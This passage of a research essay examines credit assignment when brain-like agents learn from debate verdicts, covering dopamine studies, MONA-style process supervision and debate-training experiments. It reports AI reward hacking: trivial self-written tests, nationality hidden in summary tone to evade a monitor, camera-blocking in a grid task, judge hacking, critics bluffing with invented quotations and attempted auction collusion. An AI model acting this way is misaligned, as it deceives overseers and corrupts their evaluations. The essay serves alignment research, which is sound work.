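Animals face the same problem, and their brains seem to use something like eligibility traces. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) reviews the evidence. When two connected neurons are active together, they leave a temporary flag at the synapse, the junction between them. If a signal such as dopamine arrives while the flag lasts, the synapse changes in strength. Otherwise the flag fades and the synapse stays as it was. In the simplest version of the theory, the rate of change is the size of the flag multiplied by the strength of the signal.

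The flags don't last long. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) reports that a burst of dopamine strengthens connections in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, only if it arrives within a few seconds of the activity it is paired with.

*Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* (Tang, Paixao and colleagues, 2023) found a similar window in behaviour. The researchers recorded the movements of mice in an open space and sorted them into more than 30 actions per animal. Whenever a mouse performed one chosen action, a computer used light to trigger a burst of dopamine. The chosen action became significantly more common after only 10 to 15 bursts. At first, similar actions also became more common, as did whatever the mouse had happened to do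 in the 1.2 seconds before a burst, but actions that followed the burst did not. With more practice, the mice narrowed their behaviour down to the action that triggered the dopamine.

In a second experiment, 14 out of 15 mice learned to perform two actions in order, with any amount of time allowed in between. The mice that had naturally left a long gap between the two actions learned more slowly, and often improved suddenly once the gap shrank to less than two to four seconds. The mice worked out the later action before the earlier one, much as value moves backwards along the chain in temporal-difference learning.

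A three-second window would cover about 30 of the agent's 6,000 thoughts, or half a percent of the debate. If the agent's learning rule were like the one in these mice, the verdict would directly train only those last 30 or so thoughts. Earlier thoughts would be trained only if value moved back to them, or if the agent recalled them when the verdict arrived.

The window might be longer when rewards are rare. In the standard account, dopamine carries a temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things are than expected. In 2022, Jeong and colleagues proposed a different model, called ANCCR. In it, a reward prompts the animal to look back and learn which events tend to come before rewards, and dopamine signals that something is a likely cause. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the model's memory of earlier events fades at a rate that depends on the usual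 time between rewards. An agent that received one verdict every ten minutes would then look back much further than an animal rewarded every few seconds.

The best evidence for this account comes from *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). Mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water, with one minute between trials for one group of 19 and ten minutes for another 19. The first group began licking in anticipation after 94 trials on average, and the second after 8.8. Both groups therefore needed about an hour and a half of training, even though the second had about a tenth as many trials. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

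ANCCR predicts that the speed of learning depends on spacing in this way. Ordinary temporal-difference models don't explain the pattern, though researchers could fit it by adjusting the speed of learning, which those models treat as a free setting. If the same rule applied to debate, an agent could learn as much from a judge who gave six verdicts an hour as from one who gave fifty. The experiment shows that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are widely spaced. It doesn't show whether a mouse can credit a reward to something it did nine minutes earlier, because the sugar came only about a second after the tone.

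Other experiments favour the standard account. Qian and colleagues trained mice to associate a cue with a reward, then added extra rewards. The original association weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when another cue signalled them. They argued that this fits forward prediction, since a reward predicted by another cue should not reduce the first cue's value. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as similar. Every signalled reward would then still follow some cue, which would protect the original association. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* applies a temporal-difference model to the same kind of experiment. The dispute is unresolved, and designers could build an agent on either principle or both.

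Some learning from rewards may not need dopamine. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, mice made a choice that led to a second stage and then to a possible reward. Stimulating their dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome did not make them repeat the choice, though it did make them start the next trial sooner. According to the paper, real rewards affected their choices because the mice used them to infer the current state of the task. The dopamine seems to have made the mice keener to continue without helping them learn which choice had been right.

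### Why one good meal can be enough

Byrnes would say that much of this difficulty arises only in agents that can't plan. In *Reward button alignment*, he points out that people reached the Moon without millions of practice attempts. They expected success to bring good things such as status and job security, and they worked out how to succeed. The person who returns to a restaurant after one delicious meal plans the same way when they book a table and find out which bus to take while the road is closed.

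This works because the meal raises the value of being at the restaurant. The world model predicts that a certain bus goes there, so the thought of taking that bus scores well, even though it has never led to a reward before. The agent looks ahead from a possible plan to something it already wants, so credit doesn't have to travel backwards through thousands of thoughts first.

This argument seems right about what an agent would want. Mice are much worse planners than people, yet they learned a simple association from nine well-spaced rewards or a dozen bursts of dopamine. A brain-like agent that already understood debates could plausibly start wanting to win them after a few verdicts. It would then use everything it knew about medicine, rhetoric and judges to win.

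An agent can learn which choices tend to win without learning which steps of its reasoning were sound. A win-or-loss verdict carries at most one bit of information, so sorting 6,000 unrelated thoughts into sound and unsound ones would take at least 6,000 verdicts, even with a perfect judge. Thoughts are related, which makes this easier. If the agent's reasoning depended on 50 habits, such as checking for drug interactions, 50 bits might be enough in principle. In practice it would take many more, because each verdict reflects all the habits at once, along with the opponent's performance and the judge's mistakes.

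An agent with a good world model could learn faster by analysing its debates afterwards. It could imagine the warfarin debate with the blood tests mentioned and predict how the judge would have voted. If the prediction was accurate, one such comparison could replace thousands of real debates. The agent could also learn from everything the judge asked or wrote, which would give it far more information than the one-bit verdict. Hung and colleagues suspect that people use abilities like these to connect causes with distant effects, and note that people often do this quickly but sometimes get it wrong.

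But this analysis explains only the votes. The agent already knew from its medical reading that paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect, and no number of verdicts from a judge who missed the problem would have taught it that. The few-rewards argument therefore makes verdicts look much better at producing an agent that wants to win than one that reasons well. The agent's standards of reasoning would have to come mostly from other sources, such as making predictions about the world and finding out which were wrong.

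What the agent first came to want would also depend on what was easy to credit for the reward. A visible button press is easy to credit because it comes just before the reward, whereas Byrnes considers more abstract goals, such as wanting to be helpful, much harder to instil. Even with the button hidden, a debate has a noticeable event near the end, usually the closing statement. Careful reasoning is spread over the whole ten minutes and may look much like careless reasoning until it is checked. An agent that learned from verdicts would probably learn to value a strong closing statement long before it learned to value checking its facts in the first minute.

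## Should credit from a verdict stop at the edge of the debate?

A brain-like agent's values keep changing after a verdict, as it reads, answers messages and prepares for the next debate. If credit from later verdicts can reach this period, the agent will learn to value anything that made those verdicts easier to win, whether or not it involved arguing.

### Three debates in one morning

Suppose the agent has three ten-minute debates with the same judge, twenty minutes apart. As before, it has ten thoughts a second and a discount factor of 0.9999 per thought.

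| Time | What happens | Verdict, or weight of later verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:10 | Debate 1, about warfarin | Verdict 0.75 |
| 9:15 | The agent picks its next question from a list, preferring an easy one about cough syrup to a hard one about kidney disease | 22% of verdict 2, 4% of verdict 3 |
| 9:30–9:40 | Debate 2, about cough syrup | Verdict 1.0 |
| 9:45 | The agent sends the judge a short guide to weighing medical evidence, which favours the kind of citation the agent is good at finding | 22% of verdict 3 |
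| 10:00–10:10 | Debate 3, on a question somebody else chose | Verdict 0.875 |

The agent would need many similar mornings before value reached this far back, but even small weights can decide a choice. If easy questions bring an average verdict of 0.95 and hard ones 0.6, those verdicts are worth 0.21 and 0.13 at 9:15. If nothing else rewards the choice, the agent learns to pick easy questions. The guide is more worrying because it changes the judge. Even if everything in it is true and the agent wrote the first one to be helpful, the agent is still rewarded for it, and the next guide will probably favour the agent's strengths a little more.

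A discount factor low enough to erase credit from a verdict 25 minutes away would also erase most of the credit that a debate's first thoughts get from their own verdict. Discounting depends only on elapsed time, so designers who want credit to stop at the start of a debate have to cut it off there.

### Rewarding a step before its consequences

The older name for the proposed solution, process-based supervision, comes from *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post by the research organisation Ought that gives most of the credit for its ideas to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a version at Google DeepMind that they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The optimization is myopic because training ignores rewards from later steps, and the approval is non-myopic because the overseer who gives it considers the future.

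Byrnes describes the procedure in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*. The agent thinks in a closed environment, where it can't affect anything outside, and proposes a step, such as sending an email. Now and then the overseers freeze the agent and score the proposal, perhaps against some alternatives, before anyone carries it out. The score trains only the agent's thoughts since its previous step. When the agent sends the email, it can learn what happens next, but rewards from those events don't train the thoughts that led to the email.

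Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each r is the reward for one step. MONA maximises r₁ + A₁, where A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. For a temporal-difference learner, this means that updates stop at the step boundary. Within a step, each thought still learns from the value of the next one. At the last thought, the designers delete the term for the value of whatever follows, which leaves:

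δ = r + A − V(now)

Suppose the overseer gives the easy cough-syrup question an approval of 0.50 and the hard kidney question 0.55, because settling the kidney question would be more useful. An ordinary learner adds the discounted verdicts, gets 0.71 for the cough-syrup question and 0.68 for the kidney question, and picks the cough-syrup question. The MONA learner compares only the approvals and picks the kidney question. The designers also have to clear the eligibility traces at the edge of the debate and stop any memory-based method from sending credit across it.

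Where to stop credit is a design choice. A verdict is a kind of foresight about the patient, because the judge rules before anyone takes a tablet, but it is an outcome of the agent's separate replies. Farquhar and colleagues end a step whenever the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to, so each reply in a debate would count as a step. Cutting credit only at the edge of the debate is looser. It stops the agent from profiting from the guide, but the agent could still learn to plant an ambiguous phrase in its first reply and exploit it in its last.

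Debate could also supply the approval. In the comments on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a reader described a computer-using agent for which two models would debate each action before a third scored it. He worried that the agent would learn actions that look good to the judge but accomplish nothing. Another commenter suggested having a human mark down any leap in reasoning they couldn't follow, even a correct one. Shah thought the plan was reasonable but saw no need for debate with such weak agents, since an ordinary human overseer would be enough. Verdicts used this way would rate single actions in advance, which differs from deciding who won a debate.

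### What happened when researchers cut the credit

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on language models and in a small simulated world. In their main comparisons, both kinds of learner received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards could train earlier steps.

In one task, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how thorough they were. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner had learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA learner earned less reward during training but wrote better programs, as measured by tests that neither learner had seen. This result held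 across ten training runs for each method. However, the researchers had to tell the model that it was "a bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

The second task more closely resembles an agent leaving notes for itself. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

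The ordinary learner beat that ceiling, and a monitor looking for references to nationality found almost none. The learner had learned to write gloomier summaries for English applicants than for otherwise identical Welsh ones, and to use their tone to make its decision. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The MONA learner scored about 0.4 with or without the switch. These results come from five runs of each method. In one extra experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary learner still hid nationality in its tone. They suspect it already avoided the subject before this training.

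The benefit depended on approval that ignored outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the MONA learner also began hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. Scoring a debater's replies by how often continuations from them win would similarly reward a reply for misleading the judge later on.

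In the third task, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a grid. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and score twice. The more steps ahead the agent optimised, the more often it cheated. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and the training removed the habit. This matters because a continual learner might pick up bad habits before anybody installs a boundary.

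*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the released data for this task. The ordinary learner cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time, while MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. But the approval in those runs came from a perfect calculation of what a well-behaved agent should do. When Heath replaced that calculation with simple models trained on examples, the best run still had no cheating but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million and ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has few opportunities to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe.

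None of these tasks involved a series of contests. Farquhar and colleagues also tried one that did, in which two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. Under MONA, the agents learned from one auction at a time, and under ordinary training they learned from the whole series. The researchers expected the agents under ordinary training to collude by taking turns winning at a very low price. The agents experimented with this, even hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but ended up competing honestly under both methods. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training several agents over long episodes. This experiment came closest to testing what happens when credit crosses from one debate to the next, but it was inconclusive.

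### What the short horizon costs

Byrnes accepts that the method does what it was designed to do. Without it, an agent might gain a little improper influence by accident, do better as a result, and receive a reward that makes it try for more. The method prevents this reinforcement by ensuring that no reward connects the influence to its benefits. Karnofsky claims little more for it, describing the benefit in his forum replies, collected in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, as "pretty much just that you aren't differentially reinforcing dangerous behavior".

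Even that depends on a properly closed environment. Byrnes gave Karnofsky the example of an agent that breaks into a website to read a textbook while preparing its proposal. The break-in improves the proposal, so the overseers unknowingly reward it. Karnofsky suggested restricting what the agent can do while it generates the alternatives that overseers compare. For a debater, private preparation would have to exclude contact with the judge.

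The agent would still learn to persuade whoever scores its steps. Byrnes expects its explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the overseers can't check. Karnofsky replies that making proposals look better than they are isn't the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping control, and Byrnes is inclined to agree. That is less reassuring for debate, which is supposed to expose flawed arguments that look good.

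They disagree more about desires for the distant future. Byrnes thinks these would probably form anyway, because an agent that predicts its overseer's approval has to think about the consequences the overseer cares about, and may come to care about some of them itself. Karnofsky thinks dangerous aims are noticeably less likely to arise this way than from rewarding unintended behaviour directly. He is optimistic partly because he expects advanced AI to come mostly from imitating human text, though he thinks the argument also works for an agent trained only by reinforcement learning. Byrnes is planning for an agent that learns far more by its own trial and error.

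Byrnes's stronger objection is that the agent wouldn't get much done. He compares it to an employee who writes an email firmly believing that the world will end just before it is sent, and that a boss at the gates of heaven will then judge whether sending it seemed like a good idea. This employee has no interest in whether the email works, and also knows things that the boss doesn't. If an agent designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier how hot it gets its steel when tempering bolts, an overseer would need to know a great deal about the project to tell that question from a thousand similar ones that lead nowhere. Byrnes thinks such an agent could lose so much capability that it "just plain can't do anything of significance". In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he gives this as his main reason for rejecting MONA, with the long-term desires as a secondary worry.

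Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has a drawback. They doubt it could have produced AlphaGo's move 37, which baffled expert Go players but proved brilliant, and they don't recommend the method for current systems. But an overseer can often recognise a good plan without being able to invent it, and the agent can explain its reasons. Shah adds that the overseer sees what has happened so far. If the agent clicks the wrong link while booking a restaurant, the overseer can approve of going back and then of clicking the right one. He would also usually let the overseer see the immediate result of each action.

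That answers part of Byrnes's objection. A failed email can lower the approval for sending another like it, even though nobody punishes the first one afterward. This helps much less when only the agent has the important knowledge, as it would after years of debates. The experiments can't settle this, because in both language-model tasks the overseer could read everything relevant in a page or two. The drawback might be tolerable for choosing debate questions, which an overseer can evaluate fairly easily, but severe for original research between debates.

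### Can a continual learner keep the boundary?

In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Shah points out that every training method rewards actions over a limited period, which is currently short, so training shouldn't do much to reinforce plans whose benefits come later. Byrnes replies that a brain-like agent can plan further ahead than its training period, as his ten-year-old does with a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expects the period to grow to a year or even ten years, because the most valuable work depends on long memory.

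Byrnes's reply identifies a weakness in the boundary that the experiments were not designed to reveal. The boundary stops credit from travelling back, but the agent can still predict what will happen on the other side. At 9:15, the agent considers the cough-syrup question. Its world model predicts an easy debate, and its value function has learned from inside earlier debates that such positions are worth about 0.95. The plan therefore looks attractive even though no credit has ever crossed the boundary.

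Approval can correct this. If the overseer scores the choice at 0.50, then δ = 0.50 − 0.95 = −0.45, and the agent learns that choosing an easy question is worth less than it seemed. Byrnes concedes that this kind of training would discourage an agent from giving up approval now for reward later. But the correction only works on choices that overseers score, and they score a small fraction. An unfamiliar plan with a large payoff might get no correction until the agent had carried it out.

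Stopping the agent from imagining future debates when it makes choices outside them would restrict its ability to plan ahead, which is much of what makes a brain-like agent useful. Deleting its memories of the judge after each debate would end its continual learning. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge a related risk that an agent may reason about its own goals and, in a single step, commit its future selves to them. One reader compared the agent at successive steps to generations of people, each of which cares only about itself but can still constrain the next. Shah agreed that this could happen if the overseer were bad enough. A continual learner's successive selves would also share one memory, so they could coordinate far more easily than generations of people can.

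The judge's memory can also affect a verdict. An overseer might sincerely approve of the 9:45 guide because it is accurate and looks helpful. No credit from the third verdict would then reach the decision to send it, but the judge would still have read it. If the guide made the judge overvalue citations, the third verdict would reward citations *within* the debate, and the boundary wouldn't prevent that. Using a different judge for each debate would help if the agent couldn't contact the new judges beforehand.

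## What happened when verdicts were used to train language models?

Judges can overvalue citations, length or confidence, and a debater that learns from their verdicts will learn to supply whatever they overvalue. *Judge hacking* means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. Researchers have measured it by training language models on verdicts about questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

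### Early experiments with assigned sides

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at the AI company Anthropic trained debaters based on the language model Claude 2. The questions were about long passages that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Two copies of the model argued for opposing answers without seeing each other's arguments, and each was rewarded according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer. The debaters became better at winning. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But there was no clear sign that more skilled debaters made a given judge more accurate, so most of the improvement seems to have come from training the judge.

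A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find that better debaters helped. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on a similar task with a fixed judge based on GPT-4 Turbo. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Training an advocate to persuade the judge without an opponent did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the lone advocate quoted fewer and repeated itself more.

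Little of the benefit came from debaters refuting each other. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two advocates who had never seen each other's. Debates with one round, where nobody could reply, worked as well as debates with two. The judge mainly benefited from seeing the evidence for both answers, so these results only weakly support the idea that debate works because lies are easy to refute.

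In both experiments, the debaters defended assigned answers, so half of the arguments were for a wrong answer. The experiments could show whether debate helps a judge, but not whether training on verdicts improves a model's answers.

### Google DeepMind's mathematics debates

Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer and measured how often it was right. The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the fixed judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The researchers hid the correct answers from the judge and used them only to measure the results. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

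The proposer's best accuracy on problems it had not trained on depended on where its reward came from:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, reading only the proposer's solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Training with debate peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for true answers. Debate closed about 45% of that gap, but the gain over the judge alone was only 2.1 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than the judge's alone, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They ran the judge-only training three times, debate four times with different settings, and training on true answers once.

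The two methods differed more after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy fell, whereas with debate, accuracy stayed level from about 40% of the way through training. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and partly because half of each batch trained the critic.

Reward can rise without any improvement in accuracy. In an invented example, a proposer writes 100 solutions to mathematics problems, and 70 are right. At first the judge accepts 60 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.70. Later the proposer learns to write in a way that impresses the judge, who now accepts 69 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.96, although the proposer is no better at mathematics.

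Kenton and colleagues track this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the example, the score falls from 0.52 to 0.20. At that point a wrong solution receives almost as much reward as a right one, so training will favour a wrong solution if it sounds slightly more convincing, and accuracy can start to fall.

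In the real judge-only runs, the proposer learned to use authoritative language, skip steps and add commentary that imitated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete. The judge was not being trained, but it became less careful because the solutions it read had changed, and its written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic present, the proposer still took shortcuts but did not learn to imitate the judge, and the judge continued to work through the mathematics step by step.

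Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies without a critic. They asked the judge to pick the better of two solutions, and separately they made the proposer write in short numbered steps. The comparison led to faster judge hacking, and the numbered steps led to a lower peak and a steeper decline. Making solutions easier to read is evidently not a substitute for a critic.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

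A critic, if added, can also fool the judge. The judge was biased towards length, so in preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They point out that the critic has an advantage because it can fit its attack to a finished solution, whereas the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack.

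They solved this by penalising critiques in proportion to how far they ran over a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, though at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

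Even with the limit, the critics weren't honest. The standard instructions called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because its reward was one minus the proposer's. Critics with a more combative prompt ended up behaving the same way. They pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but they also quibbled about the wording of problems and used emphatic formatting to sway the judge.

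The reward also overrode the researchers' instructions to give wrong answers. The proposer obeyed them at first, then learned to ignore them and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt is a mild form of misalignment. A model that had learned the goal of giving wrong answers might be harder to correct.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluations to 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This sped up judge hacking. A critique slowed it, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With both, training against the weakened judge produced a proposer nearly as accurate as the standard judge had with a critique alone. A rebuttal had not helped with the standard judge, probably because there was less damage to repair.

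The arguments got worse. Critics facing the weakened judge often bluffed, sometimes by making up quotations, and proposers responded with accusations and text in capital letters. The judge still focused more on the mathematics after receiving both sides' arguments. Debate can improve a verdict even when the arguments are bad, which is acceptable if only the verdict is kept.

To test whether a critic could learn to be honest if its reward depended on the truth, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using two rewards based on the true answers. When they rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well, but when they rewarded it for the judge reaching the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

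The critic could therefore learn to recognise the truth much more easily than it could learn to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge too hard to persuade. Convincing the judge is also harder than ordinary criticism, because the critic has to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Because only the final answer is judged, and a solution can contain a real mistake and still end in the right number, the judge may have to solve the problem from scratch even after the critic finds a mistake.

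### Better answers from a judge who rejects them

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics problems. In that experiment, the debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposers' answers improved throughout training, and improved more with debate than with the judge alone. But in the four-turn version, the judge got worse after about 50 training steps, mainly because it began to reject correct answers.

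The critics had learned to condemn every answer harshly, whether or not it had flaws. In the longer debates, some agreed with the proposer at first and then attacked in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. When Wells and colleagues replaced the judge with a copy of Qwen3-30B, the same thing happened more gradually.

The answers could improve even while the judge was rejecting more of the good ones because, as in the GRPO method, each answer's reward counts only relative to the average for several answers to the same question. Suppose right answers win 80% of the votes at first and wrong answers win 30%. After the critic learns to argue that every answer is wrong, right answers win 20% and wrong ones 5%. If half of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 57.5%. But the average reward is now 0.125, so a right answer is still 0.075 above average and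 a wrong one 0.075 below, which means the proposer keeps learning to give right answers, though from a weaker signal.

This kind of judge hacking does less damage than the kind in DeepMind's judge-only runs, where the judge accepted nearly everything and wrong answers could earn more than right ones. It would still stop the learning if the critic won every debate, because right and wrong answers would then both earn zero. That may have happened in the DeepMind runs without a word limit, but Kenton and colleagues don't report enough about them to tell.

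Several differences could explain why one group mainly saw judge hacking decrease and the other saw it grow. The DeepMind critics could write at most 150 words, while Wells and colleagues allowed theirs several times as many. Llama 3.1 8B may also have been easier to intimidate than Flash Lite. Kenton and colleagues emphasise the choice of problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the easier problems that Wells and colleagues used, so they had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. If the proposer is usually right, a critic has few real errors to find and has to win some other way. Wells and colleagues also report results from only one random seed and regard them as preliminary.

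The comparison matters because the two groups measured success differently. Both experiments look successful if judged only by the accuracy of the answers, but what the critics learned raises doubts about both.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

Some researchers have studied critics without training any models, which takes much less compute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of debaters and judges on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, a critique made the judge significantly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, mostly because it accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong ones. Accepting fewer wrong answers helps training more than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the proposer something false, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Rebuttals made no measurable difference.

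In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge often summarised the critique without checking it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one such failure in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. A critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge wrote a table wrongly stating that the program had a special rule for zero, and dismissed the objection. They also caution that training a model on better verdicts doesn't guarantee a better model.

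Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, imitated training by selecting among solutions. A model wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every combination. Choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy on programming problems when there was no critique, and raised it when there was one. Using the most persuasive of ten critiques instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference.

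If this is right, developers could use a fixed critic and never reward a model for attacking correct answers. But Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to train both debaters, because in their preliminary runs a critic that did not learn was no better than having no critic, or worse.

One possible reason is that selection can only choose among solutions the model would have written anyway, whereas training can find and strengthen a habit that gets past the same critic on every problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such habits, and its main experiments covered only 28 problems. I therefore expect a fixed critic to remain reliable in a short training run but eventually fail in a long one, though nobody has tested this directly.

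### Which judges fall for it

Several experiments from 2026 look at judge hacking without a debate, which shows what a critic has to prevent. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on primary-school arithmetic problems, using the approval of various fixed judges as the reward. These are the results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, after 150 training steps:

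| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The wrong answers were usually fluent and almost correct. In one, the model worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it. Training for the same number of steps with rewards for correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points but made no clear difference to the smaller one. The judges' errors can therefore explain why the smaller model got worse, but not fully why it failed to improve.

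Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. Wang tested whether the gap in strength between them determines how soon the judge is fooled. In two comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner. The extent to which a judge was fooled depended more on its initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones than on this gap, though Wang can't fully separate the two explanations with only 12 combinations. Nearly all of the judges were also at least as large as the models, so the results provide little evidence about judges much weaker than the debaters, which is the case debate is meant for.

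Using several judges may not help much either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own judgments of arithmetic answers, with little room for reasoning. The share of answers the models accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while only 20% were right. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, and a panel that required three families to agree still accepted 55% of them. Because a convincing mistake can transfer between judges, these results weaken an argument from Arnesen and colleagues. Their debaters did about as well with a second judge as with the one that had trained them, which the researchers took as a sign that the debaters had learned generally useful arguments.

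Developers may be able to find a judge's weaknesses in advance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which previously published tricks a model will exploit when it trains against a particular judge. This helps with known tricks, but a long-lived agent has time to find new ones.

Human judges may respond to debate differently from AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while reading a single advocate did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Nobody had trained these debaters to win, so the result doesn't show how well people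 would judge debaters that had spent years learning what persuades them.

### What carries over to an agent that keeps learning

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind care only about the proposer's first answer. They discard the critiques and rebuttals after training, so a critic can serve its purpose even if it lies. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

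Both roles use the same weights, so the critic's habits remain in the model after developers stop giving it the critic's prompt. Kenton and colleagues mention that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, but they did not test whether a model that had learned to bluff as a critic also bluffed elsewhere. Their own case for debate gives a reason to test this. They hope that accurate rewards will prevent a model from cheating successfully in training and then concluding more generally that the end justifies the means, but a critic that wins with a made-up quotation has cheated successfully.

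A brain-like agent would remember its debates as a critic, and its value function would have learned from them. It might still confine any habit of misleading others to debates, as people bluff at cards without lying to their doctors. It would learn this distinction more easily if it were often rewarded for candor outside debates. If most of its rewards came from verdicts, it would have little experience from which to learn the distinction.

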